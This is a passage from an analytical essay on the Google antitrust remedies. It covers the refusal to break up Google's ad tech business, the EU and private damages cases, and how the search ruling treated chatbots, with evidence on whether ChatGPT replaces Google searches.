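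The enforcers also wanted Google to pay half of its AdX and DFP revenue into a fund. Montoya describes this as a way to take back some of Google's monopoly profits. The fund would have paid for running an open-source version of DFP and helped publishers cover the cost of switching, so it lost part of its purpose when the judge refused to make Google open up the code.

### The breakup the government wanted

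The Department of Justice proposed to separate Google's ad tech business in three stages. Google would have had to:

- sell AdX within 12 months of the final judgment
- publish the code for DFP's final auction logic, which picks the winning ad
- sell the rest of DFP if the first two measures had not restored competition within a set period

Each stage addressed a different source of the problem. An independent AdX would have had good reason to sell through any ad server. If an outside organization had run the final auction with public code, publishers could have checked that no exchange got special treatment. The threat of having to sell the rest of DFP would have given Google a reason to cooperate.

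Some publishers wanted even more. One said, in testimony the Justice Department highlighted in its trial slides, "I would like to see DFP spun out and sold to another acquiring entity." The witness objected that Google had control across the whole chain, including the final auction.

### Why the judge refused it

The judge agreed with the Department of Justice that a remedy had to end the monopolies, prevent new ones, open the markets and deny Google the benefits of breaking the law. She rejected Google's argument that ending a monopoly was not a proper aim. But she decided that the rules of conduct could achieve these aims and that a breakup was "neither realistic nor needed," as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

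The judge's legal reason was that courts don't order divestitures for unlawful ties. A tie is a condition on a sale, and a court can end it by banning the condition. Google had told her that no court had ever ordered a divestiture for an unlawful tie. Montoya quotes her as writing "as Google correctly argues" when she accepted that courts don't.

This is a good argument against treating a sale as the normal remedy for a tie, but it does not cover the government's whole case. The judge had also found that Google monopolized two markets through a series of auction rules, and a ban on the tie alone would not address those rules. Her refusal to order a sale is easier to defend because she had not found the DoubleClick and Admeld purchases unlawful, so she had no illegal acquisition to reverse.

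The enforcers also argued that only separation would remove Google's incentive to cheat. According to Montoya, the judge replied that courts do not impose structural remedies to give "certainty" that a monopolist will have no incentive to break the law again. This reasoning is consistent with the caution about breakups in *Microsoft*, and it means that publishers rather than Google bear most of the risk if the rules fail.

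#### Time, disruption and the missing buyer

At closing arguments in November 2025, the judge had already asked how long a sale would take and who would buy AdX. "Time is of the essence," she said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Judge Signals Concerns Over DOJ-Backed Ad Exchange Sale* (2025). A software expert estimated that publishing the auction code would take 24 months and building the tools to move publishers' data would take 18. Google would probably also have asked for a pause during its appeal, since a completed sale is hard to reverse.

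The difference in speed between imposing rules of conduct and selling AdX is smaller than it looks. The rules may take 15 months, while the government allowed 12 for the sale. Google can also ask for the rules to be paused, although a judge is less likely to grant this than to pause a sale, because Google could close the connections again if it won. Google has also made some changes on its own, including dropping the Unified Pricing Rules in December 2025, nine months before the ruling.

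Google warned that a separation could break a system that websites constantly rely on. The system handles 55 million requests a second, according to a company statement quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*. The judge gave a lot of weight to disruption. Montoya objects that the market has stayed undisrupted because a monopolist controls it, but a newspaper that lost ad income during a failed transfer would not get it back just because the market later became more competitive.

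Google's internal documents showed at trial that the company had studied shutting AdX down, making the auction logic open source and letting DFP bid into Prebid. These changes closely resembled what the government later requested. The documents don't prove that a sale would have gone smoothly, but they show that Google had at least considered comparable changes worth planning for.

The judge also criticized the government for proposing a sale without a committed buyer. Several companies had said they were interested but could not commit before examining the business. Montoya finds this criticism surprising because buyers in ordinary acquisitions also examine a business before committing. No one could responsibly promise to buy AdX without knowing the price, which contracts came with it and whether it would still receive bids from AdWords. The court could have ordered an auction first and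 decided on the sale after seeing the offers, though that would have added to the delay.

Google also pointed out in its post-trial brief that the enforcers' lead economist had told the judge a divestiture would be unnecessary if behavioral remedies were well crafted and enforced. That must have been difficult for the government, but it helps Google only if both conditions hold, and the government's main objection was that they would not.

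#### AI as a reason for caution

Montoya reports that the judge considered AI a potential threat to "the stability and growth" of open-web display advertising, and that this counted against a sale. The judge acknowledged that AI had less impact on ad tech than on search. Montoya thinks the judge followed Judge Mehta's reasoning too closely.

AI chatbots compete less directly with Google's ad tech than with its search engine. A chatbot can answer a question someone would otherwise have typed into Google, so it may take users from Google. It does not manage a newspaper's ad space or run an auction between exchanges. If readers get their answers elsewhere, the newspaper has fewer impressions to sell, but it still needs an ad server for the rest. AI could therefore shrink the ad tech market that Google dominates without reducing Google's share of it.

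A shrinking market makes a breakup riskier, because buyers would offer less for AdX and publishers already losing readers would find it harder to survive a bad transition. Google's revenue from ads on other companies' sites and apps fell 4 percent, to $6.97 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, which Rijo attributes to changes in web traffic. But the business was still very large after that decline. Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, called it "a bad take" to suggest that no one cares about it, in a September report by PPC Land (2026).

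### Whether rules can change Google's incentives

Google still earns a fee when AdX wins. In the example with $10 from an AdWords advertiser, that fee is $1.70, and Google loses it if the sale goes through a rival's exchange to a rival's ad server. Because Google writes the software for DFP and AdWords, it gains from every small decision that favors AdX, while a separate owner of DFP would not.

The government used the history of the auction rules to argue that Google would act on this incentive. In a June 2025 filing, the Justice Department said that when publishers used header bidding to get around First Look, Google turned it into Last Look instead of competing fairly. Matthew Huppert, a lawyer for the department, warned that under behavioral rules Google would "test boundaries every step of the way," according to the trade publication The Current. The judge also heard that Google had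 violated remedies imposed by foreign competition authorities, but gave that less weight than the government wanted.

The ruling's general duty of equal treatment protects against this pattern better than a list of banned practices would, because it can cover features that no one has thought of yet. First Look and Last Look were different features, but both broke the principle that DFP should treat other exchanges as it treats AdX. Someone still has to notice when a new feature breaks that principle, and advertisers and publishers took years to understand the earlier two.

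Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's control to continue, along with higher prices for consumers, less privacy and fewer viewpoints online. Macpherson is policy director at Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had supported the case. Some of these harms are only loosely connected to the tie. A publisher that receives more of each advertising dollar could employ more reporters, but fairer auctions alone would not stop advertisers from tracking readers.

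Rival exchanges have been more welcoming. PubMatic's chief executive, quoted by Montoya, said that publishers could gain more control over their sales if more buyers competed fairly for each impression. Montoya also calls the rules a good first step, despite disliking the rest of the decision. PubMatic stands to gain from access to AdWords bids, and its lawsuit seeks damages for the years without them.

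Federal antitrust agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. That record suggests that the judge was not unusually cautious. The cases against Amazon and Apple have not yet gone to trial.

### The European Commission's case for a sale

The European Commission examined much of the same conduct but reached a different conclusion about the remedy. On 5 September 2025, it fined Google €2.95 billion for favoring its own ad tech services. It ordered the company to stop and gave it 60 days to propose a way to end its conflicts of interest. If the proposal fell short, the Commission could impose its own remedy, according to Digiday's *Google, the ‘Teflon monopolist,’ braces for even more challenges*.

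*A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that only selling part of Google's services would be enough. The Commission's reasoning closely resembles the argument that failed in Virginia. Google works for the publisher, the advertiser and the marketplace between them, and the Commission found that the company had repeatedly changed its practices in ways that hid them while keeping their effect.

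The disagreement comes partly from different findings. The Commission held that Google's buying tools had also illegally favored AdX, whereas Judge Brinkema rejected the government's claim about advertisers' tools. If a company is found to have abused its position on both sides of the exchange, its conflict of interest is wider, and rules for only one side would leave more of it in place.

Under the EU regulation that governs these cases, however, the Commission may impose a structural remedy, such as a sale, only if no behavioral remedy would be equally effective or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. Google can now point to a worldwide set of behavioral rules and ask the Commission to wait for the results. Rijo reports that Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer who has opposed Google in European cases, expects the American ruling to have "some chilling effect" in Brussels.

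Google refused to sell anything in its reply of November 2025. It instead offered changes such as letting publishers set different minimum prices for different buyers and committing for longer to work with other companies' tools. The Commission began asking the industry about these offers. In January 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The Commission has neither changed its preliminary view nor ordered a sale.

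### Appeals

Soon after it lost on liability, Google promised to appeal. In *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case* (2025), the company said it disagreed with the decision about its publisher tools, which it called a small part of its business. The government has not ruled out appealing the court's refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

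The government would have the harder task on appeal, because the judges would probably defer to Judge Brinkema on a choice that depended on evidence about engineering and potential buyers. Its best chance would be to argue that she made a legal mistake in treating divestiture as unsuitable for a tying violation, even though she had separately found monopolization. If that argument succeeded, the Fourth Circuit would probably send the question back to her, and her doubts about feasibility would remain.

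Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that appeals could take 18 to 30 months. The judge had said at closing arguments that she could imagine a settlement, but the two sides were moving further apart.

### Damages suits after the ruling

The damages suits rely on the Virginia court's 2025 findings, so the decision not to order a breakup does not affect them. On 27 October 2025, the federal court in New York handling many of the private cases ruled that Google could not contest those findings again. The plaintiffs there no longer have to prove the illegal conduct, but they must still prove that it harmed them and by how much.

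Lawyers call this issue preclusion. The Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs to use it in *Parklane Hosiery* (1979), in which shareholders relied on findings that the Securities and Exchange Commission had won against the same company. The rule applies only if the defendant had a full and fair chance to contest the issue the first time. A private company that took no part in the government's case is not bound by findings against the government. PubMatic, for example, alleges that Google also dominates the tools advertisers use. It may try to prove this even though the government failed to establish a monopoly in advertiser ad networks, but it cannot rely on the Virginia findings to do so.

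Rival exchanges were among the first to sue Google. OpenX filed in August 2025, PubMatic and Magnite in September and Index Exchange in November. Publishers that have sued include Vox Media, The Atlantic and Raptive, which represents more than 6,000 websites. Some advertisers are seeking compensation through mass arbitration, in which many customers bring individual claims outside court at the same time.

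Publishers and exchanges have to measure different losses. A publisher can claim the excess fee. If AdX charged 20 percent on $1 million of sales and competition would have lowered the fee to 10 percent, the publisher lost $100,000 and could claim $300,000 after tripling. Google can reply that AdX brought better bids than a cheaper exchange would have. An exchange has to show which sales it would have won if Google had followed fair rules, and how much profit it would have made on them.

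Teads claims that Google diverted 6.88 trillion impressions from rival exchanges. At an assumed price of $1 per thousand, that would be $6.88 billion of advertising, and a 10 percent fee on it would be $688 million. The exchanges' actual loss would be lower, because they would have had costs and competed with one another for the same impressions, and no single exchange could claim all of it.

If the Fourth Circuit overturned the liability ruling on Google's appeal, the plaintiffs in these cases would lose the findings they rely on, and Google could ask to reopen any verdict based on them. This gives Google a reason to seek the pause in New York. Publishers oppose the pause, arguing that the government's victory is strong and that the appeal will not disrupt their cases, Law360 reports.

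## How the search court treated chatbots

Judge Brinkema mentioned AI mainly as a reason for caution, but Judge Mehta had already given it a much larger role in the search case. He extended his order to chatbots, though they were barely part of the finding against Google. He also cited competition from chatbots when he refused to ban Google's payments for default placement.

### How AI entered the case

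OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two years after the Justice Department sued Google. By the time of the liability trial in late 2023, people were already asking chatbots for information, but no witness called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines. The judge found in 2024 that AI had not yet removed search engines' need for user data.

The April 2025 remedies hearing began with Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who testified for the enforcers that chatbots were an emerging competitor to Google. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in his September 2025 opinion that the hearing had been as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to AI as about reviving competition in search.

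Chatbots complicated both sides' arguments. The enforcers wanted AI companies to benefit from the remedies, so they had to show that chatbots could compete with Google. But evidence of strong competition would weaken their case for drastic measures, and their lawyer conceded that generative AI "is not a replacement for search today." Google cited fierce competition in AI as a reason not to intervene, while also arguing that chatbots had nothing to do with the markets in the case.

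### How a chatbot answers a question

A large language model predicts the next token, a short word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, mostly from public web pages, and then train it further for tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Google takes much of its training text from pages that its search crawler has visited. That collection is far larger than Common Crawl, a public one whose latest release held just over 3 billion documents.

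The judge described two weaknesses in a model that relies on training alone. It has no information about events after its training data ends, and retraining takes weeks or months. It is also less reliable on facts that appear rarely in its data, and may fill gaps with plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations.

Grounding reduces both problems by giving the model fresh search results. Suppose someone asks whether a plumber in a small town works on Sundays:

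1. The chatbot turns the question into a search query.
2. A search engine returns the pages that match best.
3. The model reads those pages along with the question.
4. It writes an answer, often with links to its sources.

A model could hardly answer this question from memory. Small search engines do worst on rare queries like this one, so a chatbot that relies on a weak search engine has the same problem. A Microsoft executive testified that chatbots treat search results as fact, so poor results lead to poor answers. Grounding therefore extends part of Google's search advantage to AI, even if rivals build equally good models.

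### Where the search results come from

The court's findings show how few sources of results the leading chatbots had:

| Chatbot | Search results for grounding |
|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google |
| Microsoft Copilot | Bing |
| Meta AI | Google, under an agreement with Meta |
| ChatGPT | Outside providers, while OpenAI built its own index |

Google grounds its Gemini models with a system called FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than ordinary search and returns a short ranked list. The results arrive sooner but are lower in quality. FastSearch relies on signals from RankEmbed, the ranking model whose user data Google must now share with approved rivals.

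Other companies can pay to ground their AI models' answers in Google's search results through Vertex AI, one of Google's cloud services. They receive information from the results but not the ranked list. Google said this limit protects its intellectual property. The Gemini app gets more, including parts of the Knowledge Graph.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had asked Google for a grounding partnership and that Google had declined. Quality problems with outside search providers had pushed OpenAI to build an index. Turley said the company wanted ChatGPT to become a "super assistant" that could help with any task, and that it could not do this without search.

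The judge did not find Google's refusal to supply search results illegal, and a company normally has no duty to supply a competitor. But the episode is useful evidence about barriers to entry, because the company with the world's most popular chatbot still wanted Google's results despite having tens of billions of dollars to spend.

### Competition among AI companies

Witnesses from both Google and OpenAI described competition in AI as intense, and the judge agreed. New models such as xAI's Grok and China's DeepSeek had reached the top ten within months. Developers kept overtaking one another, and Google's models had no clear lead in accuracy. Funding was also plentiful, with OpenAI having just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.

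Perplexity, which calls its product an "answer machine," saw its valuation rise from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2024. It had entered the market by adapting models that Meta and DeepSeek had released, rather than training one from scratch. A new search engine cannot start that way, because no one gives away a full index of the web with the systems to rank it.

Chatbot use was much more concentrated than these findings suggest. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85 percent of the US chatbot market in December 2024, while Gemini had 7 percent and Anthropic's Claude 3 percent. According to Google's figures for March 2025, ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day worldwide, Meta AI over 200 million and the Gemini app 140 million.

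ChatGPT's share of chatbot use was close to Google's share of search, but the judge saw few barriers to building a good model. Access to search results and phones was harder to get, and Google was well placed to control both.

### Getting onto phones

A person can download any chatbot, but a new Android phone already has an assistant that opens when the user holds down a button or says a phrase such as "Hey Google". The company that supplies this assistant has an advantage similar to that of a default search engine.

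Google was already paying for these positions. Under a contract that took effect in January 2025, Samsung had to install the Gemini app on qualifying phones and let users open it with the side button or the spoken phrase. In return, Google offered fixed monthly payments, a bounty for each activated phone, and a share of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue. The three-year contract allowed an exit each year. Unlike the old search contracts, it left Samsung free to work with other AI companies and give them other buttons and phrases.

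Perplexity's experience suggests how much prominent placement on a phone matters. Dmitry Shevelenko, its chief business officer, testified about a deal with Motorola to preinstall the Perplexity app. Motorola would not put the app on the home screen, and users could not open it with a spoken phrase. AT&T had also worried that offering Perplexity as an alternative assistant might breach its revenue-sharing contract with Google.

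Google removed some of this uncertainty a few weeks before the hearing, when it told three Android partners that it would no longer enforce terms restricting rival assistants. Shevelenko also accused Google of intimidating its partners, but the judge gave the accusation little weight because Shevelenko relied on the "spirit" of conversations and cited no actual case of retaliation.

Apple began building ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024 in return for a share of revenue, and OpenAI also had partnerships with T-Mobile, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Microsoft. Some AI companies could therefore get distribution while Google's search contracts were still in force, though the evidence is stronger for a company whose product was already famous.

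### How far chatbots had replaced search

The judge found only that chatbots "may be having some impact" on the use of search engines. His best evidence came from Apple's Eddy Cue, who testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and thought AI use was the likely cause. Apple had a reason to emphasize the decline, because it wanted to keep receiving payments from Google, and signs that AI was already weakening Google made a payment ban look less necessary.

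Google, however, reported that its US searches had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since 2024, when it began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results. Both accounts may be accurate, because people could be searching less in Safari and more elsewhere. Google also said that the Gemini app was taking few queries from its search engine.

People seldom used chatbots to find a particular website, a purpose that accounts for nearly 12 percent of Google's queries. They also used chatbots less for shopping and other commercial searches, which advertisers pay to reach. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the court that commercial questions are not fundamentally different from others, and companies were already adding shopping features to their chatbots. The judge concluded that chatbots had not eliminated the need for search engines but might come to threaten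 them.

### Why the order could cover chatbots

Google accepted that the judge could restrict how it distributed its own AI products. Courts may ban conduct of the same type as the violation, and an exclusive contract for Gemini would closely resemble one for search. But Google objected to sharing data and search results with AI companies, because their products were outside the markets it had monopolized and were not part of the legal theory on which it had lost.

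In deciding how to treat chatbots, the judge relied on *New York v. Microsoft* (2002), the remedies decision in the Windows case. Microsoft had broken the law by attacking middleware, software such as the Netscape browser that could have let programs run on any operating system. The remedies court also protected server software, which the original violation had not involved. It asked whether this newer technology could work in a similar way to middleware and had a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. The D.C. Circuit, which is now considering Google's appeal, upheld that decision.

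Judge Mehta found that chatbots passed the same test. Like search engines, they answer questions on a broad range of subjects, and Cue had said that companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity might seriously compete for Safari. He added that Google was itself merging the two technologies. It had put AI summaries into its search results and introduced AI Mode, which lets users ask longer questions to explore a subject.

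Google also pointed to the judge's 2024 ruling that the contracts' effect on Branch, the startup that searched inside phone apps, did not count as harm to competition in search. The judge replied that Branch's chief executive had said its product did not overlap with web search, whereas the evidence showed a large overlap between chatbots and web search.

This reasoning lets a court treat a product as a possible competitor without putting it in the monopolized market. It makes sense for a remedy, which has to work in the future. It also gives Google an argument on appeal, because the D.C. Circuit has warned that judges have less freedom when they write rules about conduct for which they have not found liability.

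The parties argued further over which AI products the order should cover. The enforcers proposed to include every product that uses generative AI, even features in Gmail and Google Photos. Google preferred a few narrow categories. In his December opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the judge chose products for which answering questions on a wide variety of topics is a main function. He also prevented Google from avoiding the order by moving its AI work to a sister company such as DeepMind.

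### What AI companies gain

The final judgment applies the search rules to Gemini and Google Assistant in full. Google had proposed looser rules for them, which would have let it license Google Maps to a phone maker only if the phone also carried Gemini. Google said this was fair because it had no market power in chatbots and because Microsoft did something similar with Copilot.

The judge found no evidence that Microsoft did. He added that the remedies were meant to let others compete, not to keep Google on equal terms with its rivals. Google may still pay for Gemini's placement, but, as with search, it must pay for each position separately and for only a year at a time. Its three-year contract with Samsung could not continue in the United States on its original terms. Bloomberg Law said AI companies were the rivals most likely to benefit from annual renegotiation.

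AI companies can also apply to become Qualified Competitors, which can get search data, results and ads from Google. To make this clear, the judge added chatbots to the definition of a competitor. He also broadened a requirement that applicants plan to compete "in" the search markets to include those that plan to compete "in or with" them, so that OpenAI or Anthropic would not have to launch a search engine to qualify.

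The judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia requires Google to answer only queries from a rival's human users, and it excludes "synthetic" queries without defining the term. A chatbot usually rewrites a person's question before searching, and may run several searches for one answer. If Google can reject those searches as synthetic, the license to Google's search results will be of little use to a chatbot. The better reading is probably that the searches still come from the person who asked, since the judge included AI companies because they ground their answers in search.

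The limits on how a rival may use the search results also follow Google's current syndication contracts, so a chatbot company's right to feed those results into a model may depend on contract terms the public cannot read.

### Investments and built-in AI

In November 2024 the enforcers asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. They dropped the request in March 2025 because forced sales risked unintended effects on a fast-changing industry, and asked for advance notice of new deals instead.

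Under this proposal, Google would have had to notify the enforcers 30 days before it invested in or partnered with a search competitor, an AI company or any company that controls a place where people start searches. Federal law already requires notice of large acquisitions, but the threshold in 2025 was $126.4 million, and the enforcers wanted to see smaller deals too.

The judge refused to require Google to notify enforcers of its investments and partnerships because he had not found that any of them helped Google break the law, and because the court in *New York v. Microsoft* had rejected a broader version of this requirement. Still, giving notice would have put little burden on Google and would not have given the enforcers any new power to block a deal.

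The judge also refused to stop Google from favoring its own AI in its own products. The enforcers had complained, for example, about a shortcut to Gemini in Chrome's address bar and about AICore, the Android software that runs Google's small Gemini Nano model on the phone. He found that AICore did not prevent other models from using a phone's AI chips, and Samsung already ran its own model on the same phones.

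The judge's other reason was that everyone in the industry was building AI into their own products. Meta puts its AI into WhatsApp, xAI puts Grok into X, and Microsoft puts Copilot into Edge. Unlike Meta and xAI, however, Google owns the most popular browser and supplies the operating system for most of the world's phones. The judge's reasoning also seems to conflict with his later statement that equal treatment for Google was not the aim, but the contract rules concern other companies' devices, where he had found a violation, rather than Google's own products.

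### Humility or misplaced trust

Judge Mehta wrote that he was asked to "gaze into a crystal ball," which was "not exactly a judge's forte." Jamaica Gleaner's *Judge orders search shake-up in subdued Google monopoly case ruling* (2025) read the ruling to mean that AI was more likely than any court order to weaken the monopoly. Vaheesan criticized the judge for relying on the "purported precariousness" of Google's position.

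The judge said that banning exclusive contracts would not restore competition by itself, and he ordered Google to share data and search results partly because AI companies needed them. The newspaper's reading therefore goes too far in implying that he expected AI to solve the problem unaided.

The judge's caution is most convincing where an order would have dictated how Google builds its products. In early 2025, few people could have said which AI features would matter six years later, and a rule about them might have protected the wrong companies. His caution is less convincing on payments, because paid defaults are just as effective when Google faces competition from chatbots, and Google can buy defaults for Gemini too. The harm a ban would do to companies like Mozilla was a better reason to allow the payments.

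Vaheesan's criticism has merit because the chatbots expected to challenge Google depended on things Google controlled. Google also had a popular chatbot, a leading model and more money than most of its competitors. So although the judge had reason to expect strong competition in AI, he had much less reason to expect Google to lose.

### Gemini in Siri

Apple's choice of AI is a good test of the finding that AI might threaten Google, because testimony by Apple's Cue was central to that finding. On 12 January 2026, four months after the remedies opinion, Apple announced that it had chosen Google's AI.

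In a joint statement published by Google (2026), Apple and Google describe a multi-year collaboration in which Apple will base the next generation of its AI models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple will use them for features that include a more personalized Siri, which it promised for 2026. Apple said it chose Google's technology after careful evaluation because it was the most capable. The features will run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, and AppleInsider reports that Google will not receive Apple users' data.

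Apple and Google did not disclose the financial or technical details of their Gemini deal, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. Earlier reports suggested that Apple could pay Google about $1 billion a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models*. That would be a twentieth of what Google paid Apple for search in 2022.

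These terms differ from the search contracts in ways that help Google's defense. Apple is buying the component it considers best, and Google gets no user data, so it cannot use Siri to start the loop in which more queries lead to better results. If Apple did compare several suppliers, the deal is an example of how companies should compete for a contract.

It is unclear whether the judgment covers Apple's agreement to use Gemini in Siri. The judgment mentions Siri and limits to one year any contract that requires a partner to use a Google AI product in the United States. Google could argue that Siri is Apple's product and Gemini is only a component of it. The enforcers could reply that the judgment's definition includes software and "functionality" that answer people's questions. If they are right and the contract commits Apple to Gemini for several years, it breaks the one-year limit. The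 rejected notice requirement would have applied more clearly to the agreement, because Apple controls Safari, where many people start their searches.

The agreement makes Apple less likely to help an AI company challenge Google. The agreement alone does not exclude OpenAI from the iPhone, but it is unclear from the public terms whether Apple may also use other models, or which search engine will supply Siri with current information. If Google supplies it, questions that people ask Siri instead of typing into Safari's search box will still depend on Google's index, and Google will also have supplied the model that writes the answers.

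## Whether chatbots weaken Google's hold on search

Judge Mehta's findings on chatbots rested on evidence from early 2025. Since then, ChatGPT has grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google has added AI-written answers to its search page. People who start using a chatbot seem to search less, yet Google's total searches and search revenue are still growing. ChatGPT's growth shows that a rival can reach users without paying for default placement. But ChatGPT probably still relies on another company's web index for many answers, and it earns far less from each question than Google does.

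### How much of ChatGPT's use is search

Comparisons between ChatGPT and Google depend heavily on which messages count as searches. Researchers at OpenAI and Harvard analyzed about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. When the researchers sorted messages by what the user wanted, about 49 percent asked for information or advice, 40 percent gave ChatGPT a task such as writing something, and 11 percent did neither, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

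Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, compared ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages in July 2025 with Google's 13.7 billion daily searches. Applying the researchers' categories to those totals gives very different ratios:

| Messages counted as searches | ChatGPT's volume as a share of Google's |
|---|---|
| All messages | 18% |
| Requests for information or advice | 9% |
| Messages seeking information | 4% |

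Ahrefs settled on an estimate of 12 percent, and seoClarity, another marketing software company, settled on 7.5 percent. Even the lower of these two estimates would put ChatGPT roughly level with Bing.

In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that its volume of search-like queries had reached about a fifth of Google's. OpenAI counts only requests that trigger a web search, but ChatGPT often searches the web when the user hasn't asked it to. Fry also did not say which Google figure, period or region he was using (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*).

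A fifth of 13.7 billion is about 2.7 billion queries a day, more than all the messages ChatGPT handled in July 2025. If messages have grown in line with weekly users (700 million then), ChatGPT now handles about 4.3 billion a day. Nearly two-thirds of those would have to trigger a search to reach 2.7 billion, which is possible if ChatGPT now searches the web much more readily. Even that would not mean Google had lost 2.7 billion searches, because people also ask chatbots questions they would never have typed into Google.

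### Replaced searches and additional questions

The best-known evidence that chatbots replace searches is the May 2025 testimony of Apple's Eddy Cue that Google use in Safari was falling. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that Cue also said AI apps had to improve to compete with Google. Google responded publicly that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. A person who stops searching in Safari may have switched to ChatGPT or to Google's own app on the same iPhone, and Google loses the search only in the first case.

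In July 2026, Google said that both AI Overviews and the more chatbot-like AI Mode were increasing the total number of searches (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). By October, Google's queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Query counts are a poor measure of how many questions people bring to Google. Someone planning a trip who once made six short searches might now ask one long question and two follow-ups, which lowers the count even though Google has kept the user. Another person might ask AI Mode for help with a letter, which adds to the count without replacing any search. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, which suggests that people use it for different kinds of questions.

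Following the same households over time gives a better answer. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used browsing records from 45,386 American households with desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. They identified 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, defined as at least three weeks in a row, and compared each one's searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo with those of households that took up ChatGPT later.

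Before they started using ChatGPT, the new users made about 35 searches a week. In their first four weeks with it, they made nine more a week than expected from the comparison households, perhaps because conversations with ChatGPT gave them new things to look up. But by weeks 20 to 30 they were making about 14 fewer a week, a drop of 39 percent.

This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the drop. People may start using a chatbot when they begin a job search or a new project, so their searches would rise at first and fall as the project ended. Even if ChatGPT caused the whole drop, the effect on Google's total would have been small at the time. No more than about 8 percent of households in the wider sample used ChatGPT in any month. If those households had searched as much as everyone else and then cut back by 39 percent, total searches would have fallen by about 3 percent. The share of households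 using Google stayed near 49 percent throughout. ChatGPT has many more users now, so the same calculation would give a larger loss.

The researchers also made a comparison that was closer to an experiment, because it used a change whose timing households had not chosen. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that used Google's Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose, but the estimated average change in conventional searches was zero, with a margin of error of almost four searches a week in either direction.

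The average combines different results for light and heavy searchers. Households that had made fewer than about 18 searches a week cut back by 3.7 a week, or 36 percent, while heavier searchers showed no clear change. Light searchers had used search engines more often to reach online tools and companies' product pages, and a chatbot can do some of what those sites do. Heavier searchers more often went on to social media, where they wanted the site itself.

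Light searchers made almost four fewer searches a week but added only about one ChatGPT session every nine weeks, so the new sessions can't explain the fall unless each replaced more than 30 searches. ChatGPT could now look things up, so some of the fall could come from sessions they would have had anyway. Some may also be chance, since the sample is fairly small.

Earlier research is mixed. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites one study in which adopting a chatbot cut searches by roughly 20 percent, and another, by Gholami and colleagues, in which it increased the number of different websites people visited. Shi and colleagues found that the same households searched more at first and less later, which may reconcile some of these results. Their panel figures do not cover phones, where people make many of their searches and where Google's default contracts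 matter most.

### Choosing a chatbot or taking what is offered

ChatGPT built its audience mostly from people who chose to visit its website or download its app. That weakens the claim that no one can reach users without the default placements Google pays for. But defaults may still matter for search engines, because people have less reason to seek out a slightly different search engine than a new kind of product. Bing had money and its own default placements on Windows, but it could not give people that kind of reason to seek it out.

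Google's AI answers appear on a page the user has already opened, so people don't have to decide to try them as they do with a chatbot. In the Bing experiment by Allcott and colleagues, about a third of participants paid no attention to which search engine they used. Such people are unlikely to seek out a chatbot, but they will see AI Overviews when they search Google.

AI Mode had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and more than a billion monthly users by July 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because someone who opens AI Mode once a month counts only in the monthly figure. Google has also combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, so some people may enter AI Mode by continuing from an AI Overview. The growth is better evidence of how quickly Google can put a new product in front of its searchers than of how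 many of them prefer it to ChatGPT.

The Gemini app falls between these cases. It had only a small share of US chatbot use at the end of 2024, but by October 2026 it had a billion users. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was losing share both in apps and on the web. Still, ChatGPT's total of 1.2 billion is for weekly users, while the 950 million Google reported for Gemini in July is for monthly users, so the gap in actual use is probably wider than those totals suggest.

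Google improved Gemini's models while Samsung was beginning to install the app on its phones, so the growth alone can't show which mattered more. Researchers could test this with an experiment like the one with Bing. They could pay Gemini users to try ChatGPT for two weeks, pay ChatGPT users to try Gemini, and see how many kept using the new chatbot after the payments stopped. If most Gemini users stayed with ChatGPT, distribution would explain much of Gemini's position.

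New ways to search also create new defaults. With Circle to Search, the owner of an Android phone draws a circle around something on the screen to look it up, and the phone maker decides which search engine provides the results. An AI company could provide them, but Google could bid to be the default. The judgment's limits on Google's contracts give rivals a better chance of winning new defaults than they had with the old ones.

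### What conversations can teach a chatbot

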